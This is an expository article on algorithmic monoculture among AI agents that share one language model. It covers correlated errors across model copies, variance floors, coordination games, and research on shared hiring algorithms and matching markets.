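# Algorithmic monoculture when many agents are copies of one model

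## What it means for many agents to run one model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or model. The decision-makers may be banks that score loan applicants, employers that screen résumés or, increasingly, AI agents. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task for someone, such as buying supplies or writing code, with little supervision. If a thousand firms each deploy an agent that runs the same model, the agents' choices and mistakes may be much more alike than those of a thousand employees. This similarity might make the agents' behavior easy to predict, especially using the model itself, since its own response to a situation would indicate theirs. It might also allow one fault to affect every firm at once, or allow an outsider who has learned to fool one agent to fool the rest.

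Agents today depend heavily on a few developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026), a study of how to insure AI agents, over 80 percent of deployments depend on just three model providers.

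### A model and its copies

A language model takes in text and computes which text is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and then normally leaves alone. The prompt is the text that contains the model's instructions. The context is everything the model has to work from at a given moment, which includes the prompt and any documents, messages and earlier output. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws unlikely tokens. It draws them more often at a high temperature, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token.

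A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model. All copies of a model have the same weights, but each has its own prompt, context and random draws, and any of these can lead two copies to act differently.

Copies of a model given the same prompt at temperature 0 usually do not produce the same text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains why. Computers round off the numbers they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. How busy the server is therefore changes the result very slightly, which is enough to change the choice of token when two are almost tied. The company gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0, asking it to talk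 about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the engineers kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Queens is part of New York City, so the copies did not disagree about any fact at the point where the texts split, even though the texts differ a good deal word for word. In purchasing, lending or trading, the decision matters rather than the wording.

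### Three sources of likeness

Suppose a thousand small manufacturers each have an agent that orders cardboard boxes, and one Monday 900 of those agents order from the same supplier. This could have happened in at least three ways.

Purchasing agents at different firms may all choose the same supplier for different reasons. They may have a shared model. Each agent has seen only its own firm's files and quotes, but the model's weights lead them all to favour suppliers whose descriptions mention a safety certificate, and only one supplier mentions one. The agents may instead run many different models and have a shared input, such as a price bulletin in which a misprint halves that supplier's price. The cause may also be contagion, in which agents become alike by observing and imitating one another. For example, the marketplace displays recent orders, a few early buyers happen to pick one supplier,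 and the others follow.

Each cause needs a different remedy. Moving half the firms to another model may help if the weights are at fault, but it won't fix a misprint in the bulletin. Correcting the bulletin won't stop firms from imitating each other, but they would stop if the marketplace hid the orders.

In practice the causes mix. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows how a shared model and a shared input can combine. The researchers put copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in groups of four. Without communicating, each copy decided whether to take part in a task, and the group did best if a third of its members took part. Each prompt also contained an identifier, a long random string irrelevant to the task. When every copy had its own identifier, the groups did about as well as independent random draws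 would. When all four copies had the same identifier, 91 percent of groups were unanimous, compared with 19 percent for independent choices at the same average rate.

The copies behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. Under that rule, copies with private identifiers make varied choices, while copies with a common identifier all make the same one. Without an identifier, 39 percent of groups were unanimous, close to the 33 percent expected by chance, so identical prompts alone did not produce the effect. Identifiers that were only partly identical could also make the copies act together. Some identifiers begin with the time of their creation, so those made in the same millisecond differ only in their later digits. The shared opening digits gave a low number, and 95 percent of the copies took part.

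Changing models may not solve this problem. On a common set of identifiers, GPT-6 Sol and two of Google's Gemini models agreed with one another in 91 to 95 percent of cases, compared with the 53 percent expected if their choices were independent. That comparison was exploratory, and Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that mixed the models.

All of these figures compare observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, which has to be defined carefully. The agreement rate is the probability that two independently run agents give the same answer. Two agents that are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions will agree 82 percent of the time even if their errors are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). A high agreement rate may therefore mean only that both agents are accurate. Error correlation, the degree to which two agents are wrong on the same cases beyond what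 chance would give, is more informative, but it also depends on a baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that some questions are hard for nearly every model. A baseline that treats all questions as equally hard will count more of the shared failures on those questions as monoculture than one that accounts for difficulty. The result also depends on which models and questions the researcher includes.

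### From corn to computing

The word monoculture comes from farming, where it means growing a single crop or variety over a large area. In one well-documented case, an epidemic of southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, struck the United States in 1970.

To make hybrid seed, companies had to keep corn plants from fertilising themselves, so they paid people to pull off the pollen-bearing tassels by hand. From the early 1960s, many companies instead used plants with a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which produced no viable pollen. According to Bauer, in *The Corn Blight Problem*, 85 to 90 percent of the corn grown in 1970 had the trait. When breeders introduced it, nobody knew that it also made plants susceptible to a new strain of southern corn leaf blight. The strain spread through the southeastern states in the spring and had reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August.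 The July forecast was 83.1 bushels an acre, but by December the estimate of the actual harvest was 71.7. Bauer puts the total shortfall at about 700 million bushels, part of it due to drought. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* estimates the loss at 16 percent of the crop, or about $8 billion in today's money. It also disputes the textbook moral that breeders had blundered, and treats the one-year epidemic as an unlucky consequence of a useful advance.

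The corn planted in 1970 was more varied than the story suggests. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) notes that the fungus attacked many varieties, which had one harmful gene in common. A crop's vulnerability to a disease depends on whether its plants share the trait the disease attacks, rather than on how varied they are overall. American chestnut trees were genetically diverse, but a single fungus nearly wiped them out. Similarly, agents with different names, owners and prompts can share a flaw in their weights.

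A shared weakness also needs something to set it off, so a good year is weak evidence that a monoculture is safe. Bauer lists three conditions for the epidemic, all of them necessary: a susceptible plant, a virulent strain and warm, damp weather. In 1971 the fungus was in the Corn Belt earlier than the year before, and farmers still planted a good deal of susceptible seed, but cool, dry weather held the disease back and yields set a record.

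The corn case also shows how monoculture differs from market concentration, in which a few sellers account for most of the sales. Many seed companies can sell the same trait, and many software companies can sell the same model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual supply chain, in which a developer trains a model, one or more deployers adapt it to a particular use, and firms or individuals use the result. A customer of HubSpot's business agents, for example, deals with HubSpot, but Staufer and colleagues found that the product supports only OpenAI's models. Fifty such vendors could compete with one another and still form a monoculture if they all used the same model. A single developer could also dominate the market with ten unrelated models without creating a monoculture. The 80 percent figure above measures concentration, and since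 each provider offers several models, it shows only that the conditions for monoculture exist. Nine of the 30 agents in the index explicitly let users choose between providers.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, trace the comparison with farming to computer security, where it became common, and then to the screening of job and loan applicants. They also showed that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even without a shock such as a blight. Later work also considered algorithms that are not identical. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the "component sharing hypothesis" that separate systems that share a pre-trained model or training data tend to reject the same people. Rejection of one person by many decision-makers is a form of outcome homogenization.

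Raghavan is now among the critics of the farming comparison. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a quick analogy with crops should not convince anyone that algorithmic monoculture is bad, and that each objection needs to be examined separately. They use the term "polyculture" for the alternative, in which different decision-makers use different algorithms. They also point out that a monoculture need not be deterministic, because firms change their algorithms and an algorithm can give different answers on different runs.

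### Games of matching and games of differing

Similarity between agents can help or hurt, depending on what they are trying to do together. Game theory has simple models of the two basic cases. In a coordination game, players gain by choosing the same action. Suppose two firms share a warehouse, and their agents must each choose a pallet size. Both firms gain 1 if the sizes match and nothing otherwise. The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's.

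| Coordination game | Agent 2: large | Agent 2: small |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: large** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: small** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In an anti-coordination game, players gain by choosing different actions. Now the agents must each pick a supplier, North or South, and each supplier has one truckload of boxes left. If both pick the same one, neither order is filled.

| Anti-coordination game | Agent 2: North | Agent 2: South |
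|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: North** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1: South** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change. In the pallet game, both agents choosing large is an equilibrium, because if one switched to small, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Both choosing small is also an equilibrium. In the supplier game, North–South and South–North are equilibria. Each game also has an equilibrium in which both agents toss a fair coin. If one agent tosses a coin, either choice gives the other an expected payoff of one half, so neither can gain by switching.

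Suppose the two agents are copies with identical prompts, and each independently chooses the first option with probability *p*. They match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)² and differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.95, they match about 90 percent of the time, which is good in the pallet example, where they should match, but bad in the supplier example, where they should differ. No value of *p* makes them differ more than half the time. To differ more often than that, they need something that distinguishes them, such as a different number assigned to each agent, or a message between them.

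Agents may also change how similarly they act depending on what the game rewards. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, call the baseline similarity of actions primary monoculture and this adjustment strategic monoculture. They found both in language models, which matched one another's actions extremely well but were worse than people at continuing to act differently when the game rewarded difference.

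### Predictable, fragile, exploitable

Here, a population of copies is predictable if the model can accurately forecast what the copies will do. The forecast is a self-prediction if the model is asked what it would do itself in the copies' situation. A fair test is whether the forecast is more accurate than a simple rule, such as always naming the most common choice.

A population is fragile if one fault can make a large part of it fail together. Fragility depends on how failures cluster, which the average failure rate may not show. Suppose each of the thousand purchasing agents has a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day, so that an average of ten fail per day. If the failures are independent, the daily number stays near ten and almost never exceeds 25. If all the failures have one common cause, then on average no agents fail on 99 days out of 100, and all thousand fail on the remaining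 day.

A population is exploitable if an outsider who has studied one copy can use what they learned to gain at the expense of the others.

The box buyers can have all three properties at once. Suppose the thousand agents are copies of one model that picks North over South 95 percent of the time, and that both suppliers now have plenty of stock. A copy predicts that each of the others will choose North and is right about 950 times in a thousand, though here the simple rule does just as well. If North's warehouse floods, about 950 firms are without boxes on the same morning. North's sales manager can also rent a copy of the model, spend an afternoon testing offers on it, find that it keeps choosing North until North's price is 6 percent above South's, and charge everyone 5 percent more than South.

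Copies can also have one of these properties without another. If every copy writes dates in the same format, the copies are predictable, but this need not harm anyone. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, the groups that shared an identifier moved together, but a forecaster who had not seen the identifier could not have predicted the direction. A model may also wrongly predict that a safety certificate would not sway it, while its copies keep paying extra for one. The sales manager can still exploit the copies, because that only requires watching what a copy buys.

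## How alike copies of one model behave

One reason to run several copies of a model on the same task is that their mistakes may cancel out. Suppose each of the thousand box-buying agents forecasts next month's price for a pallet of boxes, and each forecast has an error with a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of $10. If the errors are unrelated, the error of the average forecast has a standard deviation of about 32 cents. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it is still about $7.

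### The variance floor

Let each of N agents make an error with mean zero and variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and let every pair of errors have the same correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

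Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/N toward zero but does not change ρσ², the variance floor. In the forecasting example, the floor is half of $10², or 50, so the standard deviation of the average forecast cannot fall below about $7, however many copies are added.

The same formula gives the effective number of agents. A group of n independent agents would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for n gives

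Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For a thousand agents with ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 1,000/500.5, or about 2. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so even at low correlations a large group is equivalent to far fewer independent agents.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number, 10 agents | Effective number, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
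| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If some pairs are more alike than others, the average pairwise correlation replaces ρ. The formula also assumes that errors average to zero over many questions. If all the agents tend to guess $5 too high, averaging their guesses does not remove that bias either.

Many tasks call for a yes or a no rather than a number. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the matching formula for two models that each judge the same false claims. If the models wrongly accept a claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both accept it with probability

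p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have an error rate of 10 percent, both are wrong on 1 percent of the claims when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, on 5.5 percent when it is 0.5 and on 10 percent when it is 1. When one model checks another, nobody flags these shared errors. Among the 15 open models that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the text answers of an average pair had an error correlation of 0.25, and both models accepted 13 percent of the false claims. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 in the formula for the effective number.

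### Why copies that never communicate err together

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, directly measured the correlation between copies. They gave 15 open models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate. Each copy answered alone, and they collected 2.51 million answers. They measured errors in powers of ten, so answers ten times too high and ten times too low count as equally wrong.

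On any single question, one copy's deviation from the model's average answer did not help predict another's (the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.03). But the average answer was usually wrong, by much more than the copies differed from one another, and by a different amount on each question. The errors of two copies therefore had a correlation of 0.906 across all questions, which makes thirty copies equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. In practice, the error of a team of thirty was lower than that of a single copy by a median of 1.7 percent, and by 5.4 percent at best. If each model's answers had centred on the truth, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

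Discussion did not help much either. In three rounds of debate, copies saw one another's answers and revised their own. They converged on the answer the model would have given anyway, so the spread within a team fell by 93 percent while the shared error changed by less than 1 percent.

The figure of 0.906 may not hold for other models and tasks. The models tested were small by current standards and had extended reasoning switched off, and the questions were very hard for them. Depending on the model, a single answer had the right order of magnitude only 12 to 34 percent of the time. The copies of a better model, with an average answer close to the truth, would have less error in common, and most of the remaining error would be scatter, which averaging removes.

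A model's accuracy does not show how correlated its copies' errors are. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If it has a 10 percent chance of failing on each question, its copies' errors are uncorrelated, and a majority vote of many copies would almost always be right. If it always fails on the same tenth of the questions, the correlation is 1, and a vote of a thousand copies is wrong as often as one copy.

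### Rival models share errors too

Firms that want independent answers could use different models. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, the errors of two different models still had a correlation of 0.591. At that correlation, thirty agents are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compares more than 350 models. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This excludes agreement that occurs only because both models are right.

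On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs of models picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. One pair on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, agreed on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, as one might expect of two copies of one model. Using both for diversity would have added almost none, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

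Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies and architectures. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than the company. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5 percentage points more often when both were wrong, while a shared company added 2 points. On Hugging Face, company and architecture mattered more. Kim and colleagues interpret the effect of accuracy as a sign that newer models may be converging. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain some of this effect, because good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as an error, and these questions make up a larger share of a good model's few apparent mistakes.

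Shared errors also bias the results when one model grades another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as right when they matched its own. It often inflated the scores of models from its own company the most.

The same team had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and labelled 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand. The gaps between one model's ratings and the human ones correlated at about 0.65 with another model's gaps. This probably overstates how similar the models' errors are, since the researchers subtracted the same human rating from every model's rating. If a human rating was unusually harsh, all 20 models would seem to err in the same direction.

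### Open-ended answers

Copies of one model often give similar answers even to open-ended requests, such as for a slogan or a story, which leave far more room for variety than multiple-choice questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each of 25 models 100 open-ended requests, repeating each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. They scored similarity with an embedding, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Unrelated answers in their data scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

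Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers set too low a baseline, because any two slogans for the same phone case will share a topic, some vocabulary and a format. They instead paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, because the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

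Counting the ideas in answers avoids the problem of choosing a similarity score. Jiang and colleagues' main example was a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, some of which offered several metaphors, 80 percent used a river. The weaver appeared in 14 percent, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and many other comparisons each appeared a few times. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, 85 percent chose the river, so two of these drawn at random would both use it about 72 percent of the time.

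Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested. Neither team asked people the same question, so the models may be no more alike than their users. Rivers are a very old metaphor for time, and a thousand people might choose them nearly as often as the models did.

### Where copies part ways

Longer tasks give copies more chances to diverge. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 agents the same six questions and the same data on every trade from 2015 to 2024 in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, 100 on the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in isolation, wrote its own code and produced a research report, usually in about an hour.

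The agents reached opposite conclusions about whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety measured volume in dollars and found it grew by about 6.1 percent a year. The other 60 counted shares and found it fell by about 4.6 percent a year. Both were right, because the fund's price roughly doubled over the period. The Sonnet copies split 50 to 50, so the disagreement was not simply between the two models. These copies had the same weights, instructions and data, and differed only in their random draws.

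Agents that made the same choice produced nearly the same estimates. The middle half of the estimates spanned 0.25 percentage points for dollar volume and 0.11 for share volume. Other choices were close to unanimous within a model. To measure market efficiency, all 50 Opus copies used the variance ratio, while 87 percent of the Sonnet copies used autocorrelation. The question about the quoted spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) came with a definition, and all 150 agents found that the spread had narrowed.

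The Sonnet copies split about evenly on how to measure volume but heavily favored one way of measuring efficiency. An agreement rate for a whole task combines such choices into one number. Averaging the results doesn't help either, because an even mix of the two volume answers gives growth of less than 1 percent a year, which is wrong for both dollars and shares. Running several copies is still useful, because disagreement between them reveals that the question was ambiguous. Two Sonnet copies would have disagreed half the time, and five about 94 percent of the time.

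Despite their disagreements, all 150 agents estimated change by fitting a linear trend over time. In the human study that Gao and Xiao modeled theirs on, only 35 percent of the 164 research teams did so, while 58 percent used changes from one period to the next. The comparison is loose, because the humans had different data and mostly different questions. The agents' instructions also asked for an average change per year and gave a linear decline as an example, which may have steered them toward this method. Gao and Xiao mention a parallel experiment, closer to the human one, in which 158 runs of GPT-5.2 also used a narrow set of methods.

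Gao and Xiao then let the agents revise their work. Written criticism from other AI agents led many to change their methods, but in no common direction, and the spread of results stayed about the same. Showing every agent the same five highly rated reports had a much larger effect. Four of the five measured the price impact of trades the same way, and the share of agents using that measure rose from 56 to 99 percent. On volume, where the five reports were divided, 78 of the 90 dollar-volume agents switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 share-volume agents switched to dollars. Methods spread by contagion, and the volume result suggests that the agents copied without judging which measure was better. A pilot study in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) followed the same human study design and also found that AI analysts disagreed and that convergence seemed to come from imitation.

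Copies can differ in their errors as well as their choices. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), a test of agents that prepare neuroscience data for reuse, found that a few tasks were consistently hard, but most errors varied between repeated runs. This is nearly the opposite of the Fermi result. A likely reason is that a long analysis involves dozens of small decisions about filtering and timing, and a copy may go wrong at any of them, whereas a Fermi question draws on one body of knowledge that all the copies share.

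### Whether hard questions explain the likeness

One objection to much of this evidence is that some questions are hard for nearly every model. In *Taxi* (2026), four agents running different models reviewed 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in software and judged which were real. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if each had erred independently at its own rate. About half of the shared errors came from one software project, where the answer key marked almost every warning as a false alarm although the code looked exploitable. Without that project, there were 309 shared errors, compared with an expected 65. Some of those 309 warnings might still have misled any reviewer.

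In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) tried to separate the effect of question difficulty from that of shared flaws. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median agreement between two models was 0.498, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance given their individual accuracy. Zinner then applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that predicts each model's chance of success on a question from the model's ability, the question's difficulty, and how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. After this adjustment, the median correlation between the models' remaining errors was −0.018, which is practically zero. In a separate test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small positive correlation of 0.068 remained between models from different developers.

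However, the difficulty scores came from the models themselves. A question counts as hard when most of the models in the data fail on it, so if they all have the same blind spot, the method treats their shared errors as a sign of difficulty and subtracts the effect. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan tested whether this happens. They trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar mistakes. When the researchers estimated difficulty from the forests alone, the forests' errors appeared unrelated. As they added other kinds of model, and finally 25 artificial ones with independent errors, the forests' errors began to look correlated. Similarly, OpenAI's models on HELM looked independent when compared only with one another, but alike once other companies'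 models were included.

So the adjustment can hide real similarity between models, though it is harder to tell whether it did so in Zinner's data. With 395 models, a flaw specific to one family should stand out, and his results are evidence against large shared flaws of that kind. But the adjustment would still treat a mistake that nearly all language models make as question difficulty, and only a different kind of test-taker, such as people, could reveal it. Jo and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of joint answers, some set of hidden question properties will make the models look independent, so an analyst has to decide in advance which properties are legitimate to adjust for. They reach no conclusion about HELM. On Hugging Face, where the models are more varied, they found clusters that matched the models' origins rather than their accuracy or subject strengths, and they conclude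 that some monoculture exists there.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of copies of one model, which fell to about zero on a given question after they subtracted the model's own average error. A firm deciding whether to run more copies should use the unadjusted figure because it includes the copies' shared failures, whatever their cause. The cause matters when the firm considers changing models, because a second model will also fail on questions that are hard for every model but may not share a flaw in the first model's weights.

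## Shared screening algorithms: worse choices and repeated rejection

Employers compete for the same applicants, so a mistake they all share can do more harm than a mistake only one of them makes. If one employer underrates a good applicant, another may still hire her, but if they all use the algorithm that underrates her, she may find no job and they all miss a good worker.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

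Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms and which neither can observe. A firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate on average, but if both firms buy it, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes, whereas the firms' own rankings err independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its ranking who is still available.

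Their theorem needs two conditions. One is a preference for the first position. Take two independent rankings of equal accuracy, π and σ, and consider only the cases in which they put different people first. The person at the top of π must still be better on average than the person in second place on π:

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

Here π₁ and π₂ are the true values of the people whom π ranks first and second, and σ₁ is the true value of σ's first choice. The condition is not guaranteed to hold, because the disagreement is a reason to doubt π's first choice. The other condition, a preference for weaker competition, requires that a firm hiring second with its own ranking do better on average when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking, since a less accurate rival leaves better people available.

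Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate vendor ranking that each firm does better by buying, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would do better if neither bought it.

The proof starts with a vendor's ranking that is only as accurate as the firms' own. If a firm's rival hires first using the vendor's ranking, a firm that uses the same ranking gets the person in second place. A firm that uses its own ranking also gets its second choice if the two rankings agree on the best person, but if they disagree, it gets its first choice, which is worth more on average. So a firm whose rival buys an equally accurate ranking is better off not buying it.

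If the vendor's ranking improves until it is nearly perfect, a firm should buy it even if its rival has. Payoffs change smoothly with accuracy, so at some accuracy between the original level and near perfection, a firm whose rival buys does equally well whether or not it buys too.

At that level, both firms would be better off if neither bought. If both buy, each firm's payoff is, by indifference, the same as if it used its own ranking against a rival who buys. If neither buys, it uses its own ranking against a rival who also uses their own. Half the time the firm hires first, and its payoff is the same against either rival. The other half it hires second, and it does better behind the rival who didn't buy, who is less accurate, by the preference for weaker competition.

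This gap is not zero, so it remains after a further small improvement in the vendor's ranking. With that improvement, a firm whose rival buys does strictly better by buying too. A firm whose rival does not buy was already better off buying, because the vendor's ranking is more accurate than the firm's own and just as independent of the rival's.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, and rankings follow the Mallows model. The correct ranking is the most likely, and each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the firms' own rankings and by 0.46 for the vendor's. The firms' own rankings put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the vendor's does so 60 percent of the time. The table below shows the expected value of each firm's hire, with firm 1's first in each cell.

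| | Firm 2: own ranking | Firm 2: vendor's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: own ranking** | 1.241, 1.241 | 1.229, 1.277 |
| **Firm 1: vendor's ranking** | 1.277, 1.229 | 1.236, 1.236 |

If firm 2 uses its own ranking, firm 1 gains by buying (1.277 instead of 1.241). If firm 2 buys, firm 1 still gains by buying (1.236 instead of 1.229). Both therefore buy and get 1.236 each, less than the 1.241 each would get if both used their own rankings.

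The loss here is only about half a percent, and Kleinberg and Raghavan also report small losses. In one case with three candidates, the loss is about 4 percent. In another, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. They can construct cases in which the total falls from positive to negative, but only because they allow workers who cost more than they produce.

The effect also depends on how errors in the rankings are distributed. Under the Mallows model, both conditions always hold. Under Plackett–Luce, another standard model, sharing a ranking does no harm, so firms should use the most accurate one. In a simulation with 15 candidates where large errors were fairly common, the firm hiring second did better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy. The theorem therefore shows that a better algorithm can make hiring worse, but not how often this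 happens.

### The cost of reading the same signal

Ballestero and colleagues give an example in which every source of information is equally accurate, so any difference in the results comes from sharing a source. Half of job seekers have high productivity and half have low. Two firms each have jobs for a quarter of the job seekers. Each firm's AI agent can study either the applicants' CVs or their letters. Either source gives it a signal equal to the applicant's productivity (1 for high, 0 for low) plus random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If both agents study the CVs, they get the same signal. If one studies CVs and the other letters, their errors are independent. Each firm makes an offer to everyone above a cutoff, and applicants with two offers choose the firm they prefer.

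When both agents read the same signal, the same people get offers from both firms. Half the job seekers must be hired, so the cutoff is 0.5, midway between the two groups' averages. A high-productivity applicant clears the cutoff with probability Φ(0.5), or 0.69, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A low-productivity applicant clears it with probability 0.31. The groups are equally large, so 69 percent of the people hired have high productivity.

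When the agents read different signals, an applicant stays jobless only if both signals fall below the cutoff, *t*. The probability of this is Φ(*t* − 1)² for a high-productivity applicant and Φ(*t*)² for a low-productivity one. Half of all applicants must stay jobless, so these two probabilities must average one half:

Φ(*t* − 1)² + Φ(*t*)² = 1

The solution is *t* ≈ 1.05. A high-productivity applicant now gets a job with probability 1 − Φ(0.05)², or 0.73, so 73 percent of the people hired have high productivity. Hiring has improved even though no agent has become more accurate. The cutoff has risen because applicants have two chances to clear it, and low-productivity applicants rarely clear the higher cutoff even with two chances.

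The agents are therefore in an anti-coordination game, and copies of one model may play it badly. If the model tends to rate CVs as more informative, both copies will read them.

### Many firms, and what applicants gain

The gap widens as the number of firms grows. If the same total number of jobs in the example is spread over *m* firms, each with its own independent signal, the exponent 2 in the equation becomes *m*. With ten firms, 81 percent of the people hired have high productivity, and with a hundred firms, 88 percent do. If all the firms share one signal, the figure is 69 percent however many firms there are.

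Peng and Garg (2024), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, prove a general version of this. Their market has many applicants and fewer jobs, and all firms want the applicants with the highest true value. Each applicant ranks the firms in her own order. Firms see an applicant's true value plus an error, which is the same at every firm under monoculture and independent at each firm under polyculture. Peng and Garg look for a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they got. In this market, a matching is stable when all firms use the same cutoff and each applicant takes her favorite offer.

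Under polyculture, an applicant gets a job if her highest score at any firm clears the cutoff. That score is her true value plus the largest of the firms' errors in scoring her. If very large errors are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution, the largest of many errors is almost the same for everyone, so it cancels out when firms compare applicants. In the limit of many firms, only the best applicants get jobs, even though the firms exchange no information. If very large errors are common, however, an applicant's highest score mostly reflects luck, and Peng and Garg cite later work in which firms under polyculture end up hiring at random.

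They also tested the idea on census data, treating people as applicants and those who earned above a threshold as good hires. Five firms with 1,000 jobs each ranked 13,593 Texans using simple statistical models, each based on two facts about a person. They drew 50 sets of five models of similar accuracy. In 47 sets, firms that each used a different model hired more good people than firms that all shared one, whichever model they shared. In California, this happened in only 19 of 50 sets, although using different models beat the average result from sharing one in 44. They suggest that the errors in the Californian data may not have been the kind their theorem requires.

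Applicants benefit from monoculture in some ways. The number of people without jobs is the same under both systems, because it depends only on the number of jobs. But under monoculture, anyone who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets her favorite one. Under polyculture, an applicant's only offer may come from a firm she likes less. For some strong applicants, monoculture raises both the chance of getting their first choice and the risk of getting no job.

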